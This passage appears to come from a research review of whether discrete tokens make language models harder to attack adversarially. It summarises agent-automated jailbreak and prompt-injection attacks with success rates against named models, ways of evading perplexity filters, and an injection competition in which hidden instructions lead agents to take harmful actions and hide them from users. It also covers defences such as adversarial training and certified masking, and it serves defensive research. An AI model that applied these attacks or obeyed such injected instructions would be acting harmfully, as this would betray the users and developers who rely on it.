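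Discreteness played no part in these failures, because images are nearly continuous. Most of them were software engineering problems, and agents have improved quickly at software engineering. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. Several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. These results are from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

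*AutoAdvExBench* measures the ability to attack a particular defence, and *Claudini* measures the ability to design an algorithm that works on many models, but comparing them still suggests that preparation matters a great deal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same trade-off for defenders. Its researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to design better detectors of misuse. They found such systems promising for safety problems that reduce to optimizing one or a few numbers, but building a working environment took a lot of effort. Token forcing is close to ideal for this kind of automation because the loss is exact and a program can compute it in moments.

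### Little effort or narrow gains

These results may mean that token search seemed hard partly because few people had worked on it for long. Both parts of the winning combination date from 2024, and an agent put them together within six experiments in 2026. Tuning alone also lowered I-GCG's average loss from 3.43 to 2.51, so even the published methods had room for improvement. If a few weeks of automated trial and error can beat the results of seven years, measurements of how much computation an attack needs depend partly on how much effort people have put into improving the attacks.

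The research also takes little computation compared with the attacks that could use its results. If each of 100 experiments runs one attack of $10^{17}$ FLOPs on each of five targets, the research takes $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs in total. Spread over 10,000 later attacks of the same size, that adds 5% to the computation for each. This estimate excludes the computation used by the agent, which ran on a \$200 subscription.

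On the opposing reading, the gains apply only to an attacker who has the model's weights and wants a short output. *Claudini* stresses that its methods need gradients, which require the model's weights, and that they don't represent a step change in the strength of jailbreaks. Its target outputs were at most ten tokens long.

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on *Claudini*, went beyond short targets. They built a defence that limits how much attention each part of a model pays to untrusted text, then had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds adapting Claudini's best attack to this defence. The attacker had to use a 120-token suffix to make the model use a tool for the attacker's purpose, such as sending something or changing a setting. The table shows the computation at which half the attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from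 OpenAI, had succeeded.

| Set of tasks | No defence, or an earlier trained defence | The new defence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs |

So agent-designed attacks can produce useful actions as well as a single word or a random string. The new defence roughly tripled the computation needed, even though the agent had adapted the attack to that defence and not to the others. The amounts of computation are still small in absolute terms. A GPU sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would perform $6 \times 10^{16}$ in about two and a half minutes. The earlier trained defence, a version of SecAlign, gave almost no protection against this attack.

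Access to the weights also helped in the same study. Shilov and colleagues trained attacker models by reinforcement learning, using only the target's responses, and tested them on the same 100 InjecAgent goals. Against the new defence, the best attacker model succeeded 10% of the time when the target used medium reasoning effort and 36% when it used low. The gradient-based attack passed 50% after using less than a third of its budget. Nasr and colleagues saw the reverse in 2025 and considered gradient attacks on text unreliable.

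Agents can also improve attacks without access to weights, but so far these attacks have used whole texts instead of token search. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) had a coding agent rewrite an attack program using only the target models' replies. When the agent could change only numerical settings, the program succeeded in 46% of attempts on GPT-4.1 late in the search. Allowing it to add new kinds of text raised this to 64%, and letting it rewrite the entire program raised it to 79%. Like the comparison between Claude and Optuna, this suggests that changing the algorithm achieves more than tuning it. On models the agent hadn't attacked during development, the resulting texts succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best existing collection. The two searches behind the published texts cost \$116 and took about 15 hours.

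*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu et al., October 2026) applied the idea to a library of 47 published attacks. An agent improved 44 of them and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. With at most ten queries per request, an agent using the improved library succeeded on all 50 test requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of those to Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% of those to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The perfect score on GPT-5.6 Sol may be partly due to the use of a sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna, during development. In a smaller test of 20 requests to Gemini, the same agent succeeded on 25% with no library, 50% with the original attacks and 75% with the improved ones.

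These black-box results count against premise 4, that the attacker has no easier way in, but don't bear on premise 3 for an attacker who must find unusual strings of tokens without the weights. For an attacker who has the weights, the evidence against premise 3 is strong. Agents lowered the loss at a fixed budget on most of the models tested, mainly with published ideas. It is less clear how much computation they save an attacker, because *Claudini* compares losses at equal computation instead of the computation needed for equal success. The saving may also vary by model, since 44 experiments on Llama-2-7B brought no advantage over tuned GCG. The agents didn't try to find suffixes that transfer from open models to closed ones, but someone could use the same method with transfer as the score.

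## How discreteness affects the defender

Developers also search for adversarial inputs, to train and test their models. If discreteness makes the search harder for attackers, it makes it harder for developers too. But discreteness also helps developers, because searches over tokens tend to produce unnatural text that a filter can catch, and because developers can sometimes prove how a model will behave when an attacker changes only a few tokens.

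### Why adversarial training needs fast attacks

*MixAT* (2025), which applies adversarial training to chatbots, writes it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over inputs:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(x)$ contains every input the attacker may use in place of $x$, $J$ is the training loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples. The inner maximum is the loss under the strongest attack on the current model. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average of this loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimum. For a chatbot, $x$ might be a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, and $\mathcal{N}(x)$ the set of all strings that consist of the request followed by a 20-token suffix.

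The inner problem of finding attacks that work on the model changes whenever the weights do, so the developer has to keep generating new attacks during training. In one experiment, *MixAT* trained Llama-3-8B only on attacks generated in advance against the original model. At least one test attack then worked on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25% when training used fresh attacks.

An attack on an image takes one to five gradient computations, while GCG's original setup takes 256,000 evaluations. *Faster-GCG* measured 49 minutes for one such attack, so attacking 10,000 training examples one after another would take about 340 days. Jain and colleagues considered this infeasible in 2023 and instead trained a model on harmful prompts written by people. Optimized suffixes still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 96% without this training.

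Defenders can make small classifiers more robust by searching for attacks during training, but the search is slow. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, trained a film review classifier against attacks that replace up to 10% of the words with synonyms. The average review had about $10^{64}$ permitted versions. The share of reviews classified correctly under attack rose from 41.2% to 78.9%, but training took 271 times as long as ordinary training. Adding 12 random versions of each review to the training data instead raised the share to 60.1% and took 11.5 times as long.

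Adversarial training is no longer prohibitively expensive for chatbots. According to *MixAT*, training the open chatbot Zephyr R2D2 on GCG suffixes cost about \$192 in 2024, and costs grow roughly in proportion to model size. At that rate, training a model a hundred times as large would cost about \$19,000, which a large developer can afford. OpenAI used far more computation than that to train GPT-Red, its attacker model. Faster search algorithms help defenders as well as attackers, because they make adversarial training cheaper.

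Training a model against one attack may not protect it from others. In *MixAT*'s tests, GCG's success rate fell from 85% on the original Zephyr to zero on R2D2, which was trained against GCG, but persuasive paraphrases still worked on R2D2 for 65% of requests. When Hu and colleagues combined relaxation with GCG, they also found suffixes that GCG alone had missed.

### Training on embeddings instead of text

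A developer can avoid the discrete search by attacking the model's embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed this for chatbots in 2024 under the name continuous adversarial training. It replaces the inner maximum with

$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|, \dots, \|\delta_n\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, e(x) + \delta, y),$$

where $e(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the request's $n$ tokens and $\delta_i$ is a small vector added to the $i$-th one. Projected gradient descent finds a good $\delta$ quickly. Latent adversarial training does the same with activations in the model's hidden layers. Neither kind of perturbed vector generally corresponds to any text, so robustness against them need not carry over to attacks that use real tokens.

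*MixAT* tested this on Llama-3-8B with 40 harmful requests. The table gives success rates separately for attacks that keep the request's wording and attacks that rewrite it.

| Attack | Request | No extra training | Embeddings | Activations | Paraphrases and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | kept | 47.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| AutoDAN | kept | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | kept | 82.5% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
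| Persuasive paraphrases | rewritten | 45.0% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| TAP | rewritten | 47.5% | 47.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | rewritten | 67.5% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| At least one attack | | 90.0% | 82.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Embedding training nearly stopped the attacks that keep the request's wording but did little against the ones that rewrite it. The same happened on Qwen2.5-14B, where GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5% but PAIR's fell only from 82.5% to 72.5%. This is probably because the model learns to refuse anything close to the original request, and a paraphrase isn't close. Embedding perturbations can be very small. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), perturbations with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 changed the model's representations substantially, yet the nearest token at each position was still the original one.

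The last column shows MixAT's own method, which perturbs the embeddings of paraphrased requests as well as original ones. It stopped most rewritten requests, including those from TAP and PAIR, two attacks absent from its training, but GCG still succeeded 22.5% of the time. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training lowered that to 2.5%, but training took nearly eight times as long. Training on suffixes from a real token search therefore adds protection that training on perturbed embeddings and paraphrases doesn't.

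Part of the improvement comes from refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. On harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal, the original model complied 98% of the time. Compliance fell to 48.4% after embedding training, 63.6% after activation training and 40% after MixAT training. The activation results are also uncertain, because they come from a published model that the researchers couldn't reproduce. In their own version, at least one attack worked on 67.5% of requests.

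Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation of why embedding training helps against token attacks. They studied a simplified transformer that learns linear functions from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper bound on its error under attack that falls as the training perturbations get larger. But the prompts in their model are real-valued vectors, which the attacker can change in small steps. The proof therefore covers the transfer of robustness between two continuous spaces, but not from a continuous space to discrete tokens.

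Embedding training transferred even less well in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026). On a reward model, it lowered the success rate of gradient-guided token swaps only from 95.3% to 92.7%, while training on the swaps themselves lowered it to 68.3%. Tamber and colleagues also inserted unrelated sentences into good answers, which shouldn't raise their scores. The insertions raised the score in 2.33% of cases before training, 1.99% after embedding training and 0.03% after training on such insertions.

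### Tests with weak attacks

A developer who can't find strong attacks is likely to overrate a model's robustness. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B behind a perplexity filter. The defended model refused all 50 harmful requests when they optimized suffixes against the model alone and then added the filter. It refused none when they ran the same attack against the model and filter together.

They also measured how much a single flaw in the attack can distort a test. With a limit of 100 steps, their attack succeeded 88% of the time. Success fell to 8% when the search ignored the filter, and to 9.3% when the tokens it optimized could differ from those the model received. An evaluator who made either mistake would have reported that the defended model resisted over 90% of attacks. Using gradients to choose candidates lowered success to 42.7%, perhaps because the gradients didn't reflect whether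 a text would pass the filter. With a limit of 500 steps, the full attack succeeded 99.3% of the time.

Tamber and colleagues found that smaller attack budgets also made models look misleadingly robust, since a test that stops early counts a slow attack as a failed one. They allowed each attack up to 512 steps of 256 candidates, or about 131,000 evaluations. Training a reward model on several kinds of attack lowered the attack success rate from 95.3% to 64.7% and raised the average number of steps needed from 94 to 272, counting each failure as 512.

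### Filters for unnatural text

Searching over tokens often produces gibberish, which gives the defender something to detect. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter blocks texts whose perplexity is above some threshold. Because perplexity is averaged over the whole text, ordinary text can hide a strange suffix. Forty tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by ten with a perplexity of 10,000, have an overall perplexity of only about 69. A windowed filter avoids this by checking short stretches separately.

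In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that a simple filter caught every GCG suffix on four models and 99% on a fifth. A windowed filter caught them all. They then added perplexity to the attack's objective:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, 20-token suffixes succeeded 32% of the time without the filter, and only 17% got past the windowed filter. For 10-token suffixes, the rates were higher, at 52% without the filter and 32% with it. With larger values of $\alpha$, the attack worked less often than sending the request with no suffix. Jain and colleagues noted that in computer vision, an optimizer would quickly have satisfied both goals, breaking the model and evading the filter.

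Boreiko and colleagues reversed much of this result in 2025. Their filter estimates each token's probability from the token before it, using counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of text. It computes perplexity in windows of eight tokens, with a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary prompts through. The filter stopped nearly all attacks by GCG and random search when these ignored it. But when the searches were limited to candidates that would pass, random search with a handwritten prompt still succeeded 82% of the time on average across ten models, compared with 89% without the filter. GCG's success rate fell from 28% to 24%. The rate for PAIR, which writes ordinary language, stayed at 13%.

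Random search may have succeeded where Jain and colleagues' attack failed because it treated fluency as a constraint instead of a second objective. It also used a handwritten prompt, which reduced what the suffix had to achieve. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered.

The filter made attacks harder on some models. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the success rate of random search fell from 90% to 62%, and the median computation rose from $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ to $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. A windowed filter that used Llama-2's probabilities gave the same success rate but raised the computation to $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, because the attacker had to run the model to check each candidate. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this second filter creates a false sense of security. A single GPU could do that much computation in about ten minutes, so the delay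 matters only to an attacker who needs a very large number of attacks.

A stricter threshold protects better but blocks more harmless text. When Boreiko and colleagues let through only 95% of ordinary text, it was hard to exceed a 25% success rate with random search on Llama-2-7B. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would then block about 50,000 of them, instead of 1,000 at the original threshold. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged about 9% of harmless prompts, which they considered untenable. They suggested using a filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

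Filtering also affects users unevenly, depending on their language. At the 99.9% threshold, Boreiko and colleagues' filter blocked 0.3% of their test requests in English. After translation, it blocked 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. The filter was built from mainly English text, and its tokenizer splits text in some other languages into unusual pieces.

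Other defences disrupt a suffix instead of detecting it. In Jain and colleagues' tests, having a second model paraphrase each prompt reduced GCG's success on the chatbot Vicuna from 79% to 5%. But they found that an attacker with the paraphraser's weights could make it reproduce an adversarial string word for word. Randomly splitting tokens into smaller pieces reduced success only to 52%, partly because the chatbot had learned to refuse requests in their usual tokenization. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on randomly varied tokenizations makes models more robust without making them slower to run.

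### Guarantees for a few changed tokens

A defender can check every permitted version of a text only if there are few of them. In one of Ivgi and Berant's datasets, made up of single sentences about films, a text has about 28 versions on average. A full review can have $10^{64}$, which is too many to check, so longer texts need a different kind of proof. Some methods bound how far a change in the input can move each layer's output, but according to Ivgi and Berant, these bounds become too loose to be useful in transformers.

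Random masking avoids that problem. Suppose a detector gives each prompt a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The defender makes many copies of the prompt, hides each token with probability $\beta$, and averages the detector's scores. Call this average $g(x)$. If an attacker changes $d$ tokens, the masks hide all of them with probability $\beta^d$, and the detector then receives exactly what it would have received from the original prompt. In the worst case, every other copy that used to score 1 now scores 0. Chen and colleagues therefore get

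$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - \beta^d).$$

For example, let $\beta$ be 0.9 and $g(x)$ be 0.95, and let the defender block any prompt whose average score is at least 0.5. After two changed tokens the average is at least $0.95 - 0.19 = 0.76$, and after five it is at least 0.54. After six the bound is 0.48, which is below the threshold, so the guarantee covers up to five changed tokens. But hiding 90% of a 20-token request leaves two tokens on average, and a real detector is unlikely to score 0.95 on so little text.

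Masking fewer tokens helps the detector but weakens the guarantee. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Chen and colleagues used for changes anywhere in the prompt, even a perfect detector's guaranteed score is only $0.1^d$ when $d$ tokens are changed. They therefore set the blocking threshold at 0.000046, so a prompt can be blocked even if its average score is almost zero. With that threshold, a perfect detector's guarantee could cover changes to at most four tokens. In a subset of their tests, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average guarantee to zero tokens. They calibrated the low threshold on a set of harmless prompts, but that doesn't establish how many harmless prompts it would block in general. They estimated each prompt's score from a million altered copies.

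Because of these settings, the guarantee for GPT-4o covered only about two token substitutions. That is close to the useful limit, which the researchers estimate at about three, because changing that many well-chosen tokens is enough to remove the harmful meaning from one of these short requests. The gap widens for longer requests. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 substitutions, but the guarantee for Llama-3-8B with the same random substitution reached only 6.6. No such guarantee covers an attacker who paraphrases a request, since paraphrasing can change nearly every token.

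Continuous inputs allow similar guarantees. Chen and colleagues' method also yields a known result for images, in which the defender adds random noise to every pixel and the guarantee covers all changes up to a certain size. Discreteness simplifies the proof for text, but a guarantee doesn't require it.

### How robust current models are

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent public test, a three-week competition with 464 participants. They hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an AI agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. The attacks were adaptive, because participants could see the conversation, read the response to each attempt and revise.

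Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and Opus in 13. For every model, even the most robust, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts.

Discreteness can't explain these differences, since all 13 models read text as tokens. General capability also explains little. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Success rates also didn't clearly depend on how many people attacked a model. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the model family and how its developer trained it.

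Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The texts were mostly readable instructions, so the participants didn't need to search for unusual tokens.

Other tests give different rates for the same models. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, injections succeeded 19.6% of the time on average and 41.9% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 8.4%, compared with 1.3% in the competition. The attacks also reduced the share of user tasks that Haiku completed from 75.0% to 52.6%, so an injection can do damage even when the agent doesn't obey it.

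Newer models have improved unevenly. GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted nearly all the human prompt injections in OpenAI's tests, yet Ma and colleagues' agent got past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals on every harmful request it tried. The training protected GPT-5.6 well against similar attacks, but the discrete token format of its input didn't stop the agent's different kind of attack.

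None of these tests measures how well the closed models would resist a token search with full access to their weights. The closest evidence is from Shilov and colleagues' experiments on a defended open model, where a token search that used the weights did better than attacker models that saw only the replies. If closed models are similar, their resistance to token search may depend more on developers keeping the weights secret than on the discreteness of text.
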